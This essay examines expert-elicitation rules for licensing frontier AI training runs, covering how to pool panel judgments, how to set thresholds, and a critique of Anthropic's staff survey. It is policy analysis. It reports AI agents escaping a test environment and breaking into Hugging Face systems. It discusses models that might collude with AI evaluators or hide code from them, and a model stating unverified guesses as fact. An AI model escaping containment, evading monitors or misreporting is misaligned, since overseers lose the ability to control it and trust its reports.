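# Expert-Elicitation Rules for Approving Frontier AI Training Runs

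## The licensing decision and the parts of a panel-based rule

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probability judgments from experts and recording their reasons. Engineers and earth scientists have used it for nuclear plants, earthquakes, volcanoes and rocket launches, where decisions were needed before enough accidents had happened to estimate the risk by counting them. An expert-elicitation rule for frontier AI would apply this procedure to training the most powerful AI systems. A regulator or a treaty's governing body would question a panel of experts, combine their answers into one probability of a defined harm, and use that probability to decide whether to license, delay or refuse the training run.

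A training run is the computation that turns data into an AI model by adjusting the model's internal parameters, which often number many billions. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, such as additions and multiplications. The idea of requiring a licence for such runs has reached the UN Security Council, where Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for frontier AI licensing in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

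A regulator has to decide whether to license a training run before there is evidence of how risky the new system will be. The risk of an AI catastrophe can't be calculated the way an aviation authority divides crashes by flights, because no such catastrophe has happened, and the record so far covers only weaker systems than the one the applicant wants to build. The decision therefore depends on judgment. If the regulator doesn't ask experts for a numerical estimate, an official or the company applying for the licence makes that judgment instead, and probably nobody writes it down in a form that others can check.

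Many experts have already estimated the risk from AI, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, collects several of their estimates. Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These figures describe different events, and all of them concern AI in general. A licensing authority needs to know how much danger one particular run would add, which is harder to estimate, and hardly any of these experts has publicly given such an estimate.

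### Five terms

Someone planning an outdoor wedding meets most of the ideas involved.

A **probability judgment** is a person's stated degree of belief that something will happen. For example, a neighbour might look at the sky and say there is a 30% chance of rain that afternoon.

Experts can likewise express uncertainty about a quantity with **quantiles**. Suppose the couple have invited 100 people and ask the bride's mother how many will come. If her 5% quantile is 60, she thinks there is a one in twenty chance that 60 or fewer will come. Her 50% quantile, the median, might be 75 and her 95% quantile 88. These three numbers roughly describe her whole distribution, including how unsure she is.

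**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days for which the forecast was 30%. Testing calibration takes many questions with known answers, because one day's weather can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, since a forecaster who gives the local long-run average every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

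**Pooling** means combining several people's judgments into one. Three weather services give 10%, 20% and 60%, and the couple take the average, 30%.

A **threshold** is the probability at which the decision changes. The couple might agree to hire a tent if the chance of rain exceeds 15%. A meteorologist can't tell them whether 15% is the right figure, because it depends on what a tent costs and how much they would mind getting wet.

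### From question to decision

A panel-based rule joins these pieces in a fixed order. The regulator first writes the target question, the still-unanswered question on which the decision depends. It might ask for the probability that this run, or the model it produces, will cause more than a stated number of deaths within a stated number of years. The regulator then picks a panel, whose members answer seed questions before or alongside the target question. Seed questions are test questions from the members' own field whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The results can determine how much weight each member's opinion receives. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the best-known method of this type, gives more weight to experts whose seed answers were both well calibrated and informative. The alternative is to weight all members equally. A formula then pools the weighted answers,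 and the regulator compares the result with the approval threshold, the pooled probability above which it refuses the licence or refers the case elsewhere.

Every link can change the outcome. Take an invented panel of three and an invented threshold of 1%.

| | Stated probability of the harm | Equal weights | Calibration weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 in 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Expert B | 1 in 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
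| Expert C | 1 in 10 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | | 3.4% | 0.5% |

The regulator refuses the licence if it weights the experts equally, but approves it if the weights come from a test that Expert C did badly on, even though no expert has changed an answer. The type of average can also change the decision. The table uses a weighted arithmetic average, called the linear pool. A logarithmic pool, which takes a geometric average and rescales it, turns the same three answers into about 0.2% even with equal weights, so the regulator approves the licence. A law that only requires an agency to "consult experts" therefore leaves the decision open, and whoever fills in the rest of the rule after the answers arrive can often choose the result.

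### Approving training and approving release

A government can intervene before a developer trains a model, uses it internally, or releases it to the public. People often call all three "licensing", but a panel would know very different things at each stage.

Evaluators can test a finished model before its release, but a panel deciding whether to approve a training run has only the plan, the record of earlier models, and extrapolations from that record. Some of these extrapolations are good. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, as a tool that can forecast the model's strength at that stage. But pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve science problems, write code, and behave harmlessly.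 The panel would therefore be guessing at much of what makes the model dangerous or safe.

Waiting for the finished model gives better evidence but does not prevent harm that comes earlier. In July 2026, as Stanciuc recounts, agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered an internal test. Theft is another reason to act early, since a thief can take a model that the company never meant to sell.

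Delay, the regulator's middle option, also needs more definition than it usually gets, because an authority that orders a delay has to specify which activities stop. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of that postponement with the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of two or three days later in the model, which Lifland thinks is probably a slight underestimate. The model's estimates are highly uncertain, but the effect is small because research inside the company continues while the run waits.

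### Where current proposals leave the chain open

The best-known demand for expert agreement is the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 initiative of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the one-sentence statement in full. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control. Opinion polls can measure public support, and the institute ran one in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The statement gives no way to measure scientific consensus. A government could interpret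 it as a two-thirds vote, near-unanimity, or a pooled probability of disaster below some limit, and the same panel could meet one of these standards and fail another. The statement also doesn't define who counts as a scientist.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that comes closer to creating an institution. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency, with an advisory board of AI experts to give it "independent scientific and technical advice". Development of advanced AI would pause until the agency had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, “slow it down”’* (2026), which also described the bill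 as unlikely to pass Congress. The summary thus includes an expert panel and an approval decision, but it mentions no probability threshold or voting rule, and the board only advises. The agency could still add those details, since it would have to write its rules before the pause could end.

Anthropic's own proposals for government powers expanded during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that government be able to block or deter the deployment of models posing "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The scheme would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It would cover biological and cyber risks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined principles for legislation under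 which government could block internal training as well as commercial release if either presents "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted by Lifland), subject to a well-defined administrative process. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the combination "something close to a license to train".

"Significant" and "unacceptable" don't set a numerical threshold, so an agency can't tell from either word whether to refuse at one chance in a hundred or one in a million. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn sets the threshold for harm at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those figures specify how large a harm must be, but not how probable. The Senate negotiators behind a rival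 draft also want a power to block "unsafe" models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, but no one can apply that word consistently without thresholds for both the size and the probability of harm.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most exact of these documents about training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as likely to be fatal. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much computation as the ceiling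 allows, and Anthropic's June framework would regulate only models trained with at least ten times the ceiling. A panel would seldom have to judge a frontier run under this treaty, because such runs would be prohibited. Its hard question would be when to raise the ceiling. MIRI's researchers base their case on a probability, arguing that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, but they set limits by counting operations and attach no probability to the approval that mid-sized runs require.

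Existing law requires less. California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their frontier models, as Anthropic notes. These disclosure requirements let each company decide how much risk is tolerable, and companies have been vague about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it covered below 25% on defining risk tolerances. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

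As of December 2026, numbers of the required kind appear mainly in suggestions from outside government. The economist Jason Abaluck has proposed regulation triggered by forecasts. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a maximum risk threshold that independent assessors would enforce, such as 1% existential risk per company per month. That is a real threshold, though a loose one, because a company at the limit for a year would accumulate a risk of about 11%, more than the 10% that MIRI's researchers call unacceptable. The proposal also leaves open what happens when two assessors disagree by a factor of a hundred.

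Lifland and colleagues consider risk limits the best regime in principle, but warn that the subjective nature of risk assessment makes them vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. By December, Lifland favoured capping the computation that companies spend on AI research, and thought contested judgment calls about blocking models were unavoidable in the present state of the science. This is a serious case for doing without panels and using limits that an inspector can check by counting operations or days. Amodei's plan also includes a limit of this kind, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors. Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of 14 days.

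*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, frames the choice in similar terms. A capability threshold specifies an ability that a model must not have. A risk threshold specifies how much more likely a given harm is allowed to become, which is more principled but harder to work with. Countable rules still require judgment, but people exercise it earlier, when they write the rules. Somebody has to justify a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations rather than 10²⁵, or a wait of 60 days when the company has settled for 14. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they set their ceiling low for that reason. Their ceiling is also an expert judgment about probability and harm, made once for all runs and without a recorded estimate.

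## Defining the harm and asking for the numbers

A regulator that wants a recorded estimate has to ask for one, and define the harm so that the experts all answer the same question. "How likely is this model to cause a catastrophe?" is too vague. One panel member may count a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, while another counts only events that kill most of humanity. Their answers could differ a thousandfold even if they agree on how likely each event is.

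Vague quantities cause trouble even for people with excellent data. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a fourfold "productivity uplift" for staff using its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that readers can't tell what the figure means. It might mean that the company values the model as much as it would value having its technical staff fit four hours of work into every hour, or that tasks take a quarter of the time, which is worth less if many of them are tasks nobody would have bothered with before. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, asked about "value" and "speed" separately in its survey of AI users for similar reasons.

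### A question that someone could settle

Jason Abaluck wants forecasts about AI disasters to be as exact as betting-market contracts, which someone eventually has to settle. His paper, *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), lists five components that every question must specify. His example is the release of a future OpenAI model, GPT-7, to outside programmers through an application programming interface (API). The last column of the table adapts this example to a hypothetical application for a training run.

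| Component | Abaluck's release example | A version for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI opens GPT-7 to general API customers before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | The developer starts the run by March 1, 2027, within the computation limit and under the security plan in its application |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | One event, or a connected series of events, kills at least 1 million people |
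| Time horizon | By June 1, 2029 | By March 1, 2030 |
| Population | People anywhere in the world | People anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a but-for cause or a substantial factor | The model, an unfinished version, a stolen copy or a successor that it helped to build is a substantial factor |

Moving the question from release to training changes most of the rows. Abaluck's example specifies what happens to the model, but a company applying to train one might later sell it, keep it for internal research, or have it stolen. The panel must either average over these futures or answer a separate question about each. The outcome has to cover more than biology, because nobody knows before training which dangerous abilities the model will have. The window also has to be longer, since a run can take months and a one-year window might close soon after anyone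 starts using the model.

The causal row is the hardest to write. A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. Suppose terrorists get help from one company's model but could have got the same help from a rival's. Neither model is then a but-for cause, and a regulator using only that test could approve both. "Substantial factor" avoids this problem but is a looser standard, so the regulator should name in advance the body that will apply it. Attribution can stay contested for years, as with the origin of COVID-19, which scientists and intelligence agencies were still arguing about more than five years after the outbreak.

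If the outcome is human extinction, nobody will be around to settle the question. Exact wording is still useful because it makes the experts' numbers comparable with one another and with the approval threshold.

### If the run proceeds, and if it waits

The answer to the question in the last column is an estimate of the danger if the run goes ahead. The panel also has to estimate the danger if the run is delayed, so that the regulator can work out how much danger a delay would remove.

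Suppose the panel puts the chance of a million deaths from any advanced AI at 2% if the developer starts in March. If the regulator makes the developer wait a year, the chance might fall only to 1.9% because a competitor abroad will train something similar anyway. It might fall to 0.4% if the developer is far ahead of everyone else, or rise to 2.5% if the competitor is more careless. The panel's 2% estimate is the same in all three scenarios, but the case for delay is weak in the first, strong in the second and absent in the third.

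For this comparison, both questions have to cover harm from any company's model. If they cover only the applicant's model, the estimates omit any disaster the competitor causes during the delay, and waiting nearly always looks safer than it is.

Dates can bias the comparison in the same direction. If both questions close on March 1, 2030, a one-year delay removes a year of exposure, so the probability falls even if nobody uses the year to improve safety. Asking about both 2030 and 2035 helps separate this effect from a real gain in safety. If the delay lowers the probability of harm by 2030 but not by 2035, it has only postponed the risk.

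Asking experts for the probability of harm if a run is approved can also produce misleadingly low numbers. A careful regulator licenses only runs that look safe, so an expert may treat approval itself as evidence of safety and give a lower number for that reason. A regulator who then approves the run because the number is low has reasoned in a circle. Similarly, patients whom doctors send home early tend to do well because doctors choose the healthiest, so their outcomes don't show that every patient should go home early. One remedy is to tell the panel to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the run starts.

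Abaluck accepts that forecasts of what each policy would change are, in principle, more relevant to the decision. He still asks for forecasts conditional on current plans, because forecasts about policies depend heavily on the policies' details. Forecasts conditional on current plans can show that some action is necessary, but not which one. That choice is reasonable for a general warning, but a licensing authority has only a few options and can specify each in detail. The tiny effect that Lifland estimated for Anthropic's postponement shows that these details matter.

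### Abaluck's tripwire

Abaluck's full proposal relies mainly on machines instead of a human panel. A government agency or its contractor would use frontier models from different sources to build forecasting systems, which he calls evaluators. The evaluators would have read-only access to code, training runs and research notes at every leading AI company. Each would independently forecast specified disasters over horizons of, for example, 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, and the regulator would follow the results on a dashboard.

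If the combined figure crossed a set limit, frontier development would pause while human auditors investigated. The forecast would then cover the probability of a disaster if development resumed, and the pause would end once that probability had fallen for a fixed period. Companies above a certain size would also need authorization for training runs and deployments whose forecast risk was too high.

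The main argument for this design is timing. Many company policies require safeguards once a model has shown a dangerous ability, but Abaluck argues that by then a dangerous change may already have happened in something nobody measured. Evaluators could update their forecasts whenever new information arrived, which no panel of busy people could do. The pause also has a measurable condition for ending it, unlike the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence.

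It is unclear whether AI models can forecast well enough. Abaluck finds that the best models of 2025–26 are about as accurate as the median member of the public on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting skill. They are still less accurate than superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate predictions, so he would supplement the evaluators with superforecasters' judgments until the models catch up. He also wants proof that models with inside information can predict nearer-term events, such as the benchmark scores of unreleased models, better than superforecasters or prediction markets.

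Several of Abaluck's safeguards deal with cheating. Companies that hid information would face penalties up to criminal liability. The agency would conceal which models serve as evaluators, to make it harder for a company's models to collude with them. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities, plus explanations that only the regulator would see. Abaluck does not expect to entirely stop AI models from hiding code from evaluators. He leaves the limit for separate analysis, saying only that an extinction risk above 10% within a year would demand immediate action.

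Forecasts that change daily will sometimes cross a limit by chance, and a false alarm that halts an industry would be expensive. Abaluck requires the forecast to fall for a fixed period before a pause ends, but he sets no such period for the rise that starts one. A short waiting period or a quick human check before the pause would make false alarms less likely, but the scheme would lose some of the speed that makes it attractive.

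### One large question or a chain of small ones

Whether people or machines do the forecasting, the regulator can ask for the final probability directly or build it from steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build it from steps. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and they developed their method on cyberattacks. For each type of attack they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They then divide the attempt itself into stages, such as getting into the target's systems and running malicious code there. If every stage has to succeed, the probabilities multiply:

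P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p here is the probability that a stage succeeds given that all the earlier ones did.

Small errors multiply as well. If a route to disaster has six stages, each with a true 30% chance of succeeding, the whole route has a probability of 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. An expert who puts every stage at 40% gets about 1 in 240, and one who puts every stage at 20% gets about 1 in 16,000. Each expert is off by only ten percentage points per stage, but their final answers differ by a factor of 64. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each estimate is randomly either a third too high or a quarter too low, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about two. If all six are off in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of about 5.6. Errors in the same direction are a real worry, because someone who thinks that people exaggerate AI's abilities will probably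 give lower estimates for every stage.

Forgetting to condition each stage on success at the earlier ones can cause an even larger error. If 10% of attackers can manage the first stage and 10% can manage the second, multiplying gives 1%. But attackers who are skilled at one stage are often skilled at the other, and if 80% of those who manage the first also manage the second, 8% can manage both.

A chain also leaves out any route that nobody thought of. When there are several independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…, with one bracket for each listed route. Modellers can add a "leak" term for unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. They also warn that their method probably understates total risk when rare, enormous losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.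 Both simplifications lower the estimate, which matters a great deal to a regulator concerned mainly with such losses.

A chain is useful because each stage is easier to think about than the whole, and the result shows which stage is holding attackers back. It also makes bad numbers easier for a reviewer to spot. Murray and colleagues tested this on one cybersecurity expert by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test was tiny, but it would be hard to run a similar one on a single unexplained estimate, such as "2%".

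An experienced person asked directly for an overall estimate can consider routes to harm that no diagram shows. When experts estimate narrow stages instead, each may picture a different attack, and the combined result may describe no attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore split a stage only until an expert can estimate it, and stop if choosing the parts would add more error than it removes.

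A licensing panel could answer both ways and then explain the gap. If the chain gives 1 in 10,000 and the direct answers cluster around 1 in 100, the members either have other routes to the harm in mind or haven't thought the direct question through, and the regulator should find out which. The gap is likely to be widest for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no historical baseline, whereas estimates for cybercrime can draw on records from before AI.

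### The IDEA protocol

The panel still needs a procedure for arriving at its numbers. Murray and colleagues used the IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) protocol.

In the first stage, each expert studies the evidence, such as past incident rates and similar cases, and answers alone. An answer consists of four numbers: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within that range. For example, an expert might answer 12%, with a range from 5% to 30% and 80% confidence in the range. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce their common tendency to give ranges that are far too narrow.

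Each question assumed a certain level of model capability. An expert might be told to suppose that a particular coding task is the hardest a model can solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a given type of malware. A task counted as the hardest if the model solves it more than nine times in ten, solves the easier ones, and usually fails at anything harder. The researchers aimed for about five such capability levels for each quantity. This format would suit a panel on training runs, because the panel can't know how capable the finished model will be. Its members could estimate the danger at each level and, separately, which level the run will reach.

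The experts then discuss their first answers as a group, and superforecasters join in and press the specialists for their reasons. In the third stage, each expert gives a second answer. In the fourth, the analyst combines the second answers. Murray and colleagues did this by simulation, picking one expert at random for each trial and using all of that expert's numbers together. If an expert is pessimistic about every step of an attack, the simulation preserves that pessimism instead of averaging it away step by step.

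IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In classic Delphi, the experts never meet. They fill in questionnaires anonymously, a coordinator sends them a summary of the answers and reasons, and they answer again, often for several rounds until the answers settle. Anonymity protects junior members from senior ones, but it also makes experts slower to discover that they have read a question differently. IDEA lets the experts talk to each other, usually stops after two rounds, and does not require their answers to converge.

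Members of a consensus meeting talk until they can sign one conclusion, so the most confident or most senior person may end up setting the number. The reader of the final statement can't tell whether everyone thought 1% or half thought 0.01% and the rest 10%. With the IDEA protocol, the regulator receives each expert's second answer, given after the discussion, and can compare it with the first to see who moved and towards whom. The discussion may still spread one member's mistake to all the others, which is a good reason to keep the first answers on file.

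One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field at risk, and few people know both. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using language models in place of experts, giving them the profiles of five invented cybersecurity specialists. The models' answers closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts in trend and reasoning, which is encouraging but hardly enough to justify replacing a panel.

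### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, a decision about a frontier model came to depend mainly on a small survey. The case tests most of the advice above, although the decision was about release rather than training and the survey question was about an ability rather than a harm.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, then included a threshold for models able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Such a model could speed up the development of its successors. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Automated tests had previously shown that models fell short. Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of these tests. In one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic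 estimated that a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work.

Anthropic therefore asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better tools and supporting software could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card, the document published with the model, gave the result as 0 of 16.

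Anthropic was open about the weakness of this evidence. It published the first answers, called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and prepared a report on sabotage risks as if the model might have crossed the threshold. It had not set a rule in advance for how many positive answers would count.

The company's February 2026 Risk Report then used the survey as the main support for a broader claim, that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR examined this use of the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR saw the questionnaire and found that the lowest available answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 49%, so the result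 would still have been 0 of 16 if all 16 had believed the chance was 40%.

The wording of the key question was also slanted. The questionnaire opened neutrally enough, telling staff that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" the company's next safety level, but the table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing could nudge people towards understating the model's capabilities. It had the same worry about the follow-up conversations, because people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of them, and had no reason to think the pressure was strong.

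Even a friendly follow-up would have biased the count, because Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied more risk, so the count could go down but not up. If some of the five had misread the question, some of the other eleven may have too, but nobody checked. Under the IDEA protocol, all 16 would have discussed the question together and then answered it again.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's more accurate summary is that fifteen participants ended up below 50% and one did not directly answer. The risk report also left out that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR removed these two points from an updated version of its review because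 it expected Anthropic to correct them. When METR (2026) published both versions in May, it recommended the original.

METR also objected that Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in all dangerous fields without justifying that choice, and that it treated full automation as the danger. METR argued that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, and "no drop-in replacement" would remain true. Based on its own randomized trials with software developers, METR also doubted that staff could give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work.

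METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, which if anything makes the review's criticism more credible. A panel judging a training run would have neither tests of the model nor a record of its public use.

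Outside critics went further. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, did not expect the model to be dangerous, but he called the process "flimsy" and pointed to groupthink and social pressure among employees judging their own company's product.

METR suggested easy fixes. Anthropic could add an option such as "<1% chance" or let people write any percentage, survey more people, describe how long each had used the model, and word the questions neutrally. Another fix, which follows from Abaluck's list, is to replace "drop-in replacement" with a testable outcome, because no later event could show who was right about the undefined term. Anthropic could have asked whether the model would complete a stated set of week-long tasks by a stated date, as judged by reviewers who didn't know whose work they were grading. That question would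 have had an answer three months later.

Anthropic changed its method during 2026, mostly by relying less on the survey. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, it surveyed 18 people. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its supporting software. This time the company published the answers without following up with respondents, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. The threshold had also changed, and a model now met it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short, now relying mainly on the judgment of one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched them work. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard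 to explain to outsiders.

In June, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, it again named everyday experience with the model as the most significant factor. It cited failures from a sample of 886 uses, including 41 in which the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relies on the same kind of experience, an index of benchmark scores, and internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research. It reports no staff vote. Anthropic publishes only some of the internal measures, for competitive reasons. In its next risk report, in August, the company kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

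A company probably learns more from months of daily use than from 16 survey answers, but that use is much harder for anyone else to check. METR could find the fault in the survey because it could read the questionnaire and count the answers.

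## Choosing the panel

All 16 people who answered Anthropic's staff survey worked for the company whose model they were judging, a weakness that better wording would not have fixed. The choice of members shapes a panel's average, and much of that selection happens years before a regulator draws up a list.

A regulator that recruits from alignment groups will tend to get higher risk estimates than one that recruits from developers, even if people in both places are equally able and honest. People who think advanced AI could kill a great many people have a reason to go into alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while those who think the danger is manageable have less reason to turn down a well-paid job at a developer. Daily work probably widens the gap, since colleagues read the same papers and talk mostly to each other.

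The sorting is far from complete. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. In September an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). A colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Resignations can add to the sorting, because if the most worried employees leave, a company's remaining staff will be less worried on average than the people it hired.

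The definition of an expert also matters. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got answers from about 10% of them. Many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and those who knew these ideas least were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn them, while those who find the idea absurd stop reading early. In either case, a regulator that requires knowledge of the safety literature will probably get a higher average estimate of catastrophic risk than one that requires publications in machine learning.

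Other rules could make the average panelist more worried or less, and nobody can predict which. Requiring a security clearance would exclude most foreign researchers, and holding week-long meetings would exclude people who can't leave their laboratories.

### Why a larger panel doesn't cure a biased one

A regulator that suspects its ten panel members lean one way will gain little by appointing ninety more if it recruits them through the same process.

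The calculation is easiest in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). An error of 1 on this scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7, turning a true risk of 1% into an estimate of 2.7%, or 0.1% into 0.27%.

Suppose each member's answer misses the truth by b + u, where b is the bias that all members share because of how the regulator chose them, and u differs between members. Over all the people the regulator might have picked, u averages zero and has standard deviation s. Any two members' values of u have correlation r, because members rely on some of the same evidence and arguments.

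If the analyst averages n answers in log-odds, b survives untouched, since every answer contains it. The variance of the rest is the sum of n individual variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², divided by n²:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding the squared bias gives the panel's mean squared error:

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. Take b = 1, s = 1.5 and r = 0.3, which are invented but not outlandish values. The mean squared error is 3.25 with one expert, 1.83 with ten and 1.69 with a hundred, and it cannot fall below 1.675 however large the panel. In terms of odds, the typical error falls from a factor of 3.9 with ten members to 3.7 with a hundred. Halving the bias of a ten-member panel would help much more than adding ninety members, reducing the mean squared error to 1.08 and the typical error to a factor of 2.8.

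Correlation between members' errors alone makes most extra members redundant. At r = 0.3, a hundred people reduce the individual part of the error only as much as three or four independent people would.

A large panel can also look far more accurate than it is. The regulator sees only how much the members disagree with each other. In this example, that disagreement would give a conventional standard error of about 0.13 for a hundred members, but the typical error is 1.3, ten times larger. Nobody has measured b or r for judgments about AI catastrophe, and b can't be estimated from the answers alone, because a panel whose members all lean the same way looks just like one whose members are right.

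### Who answers surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people in October 2023 who had recently published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Depending on the wording of the question, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

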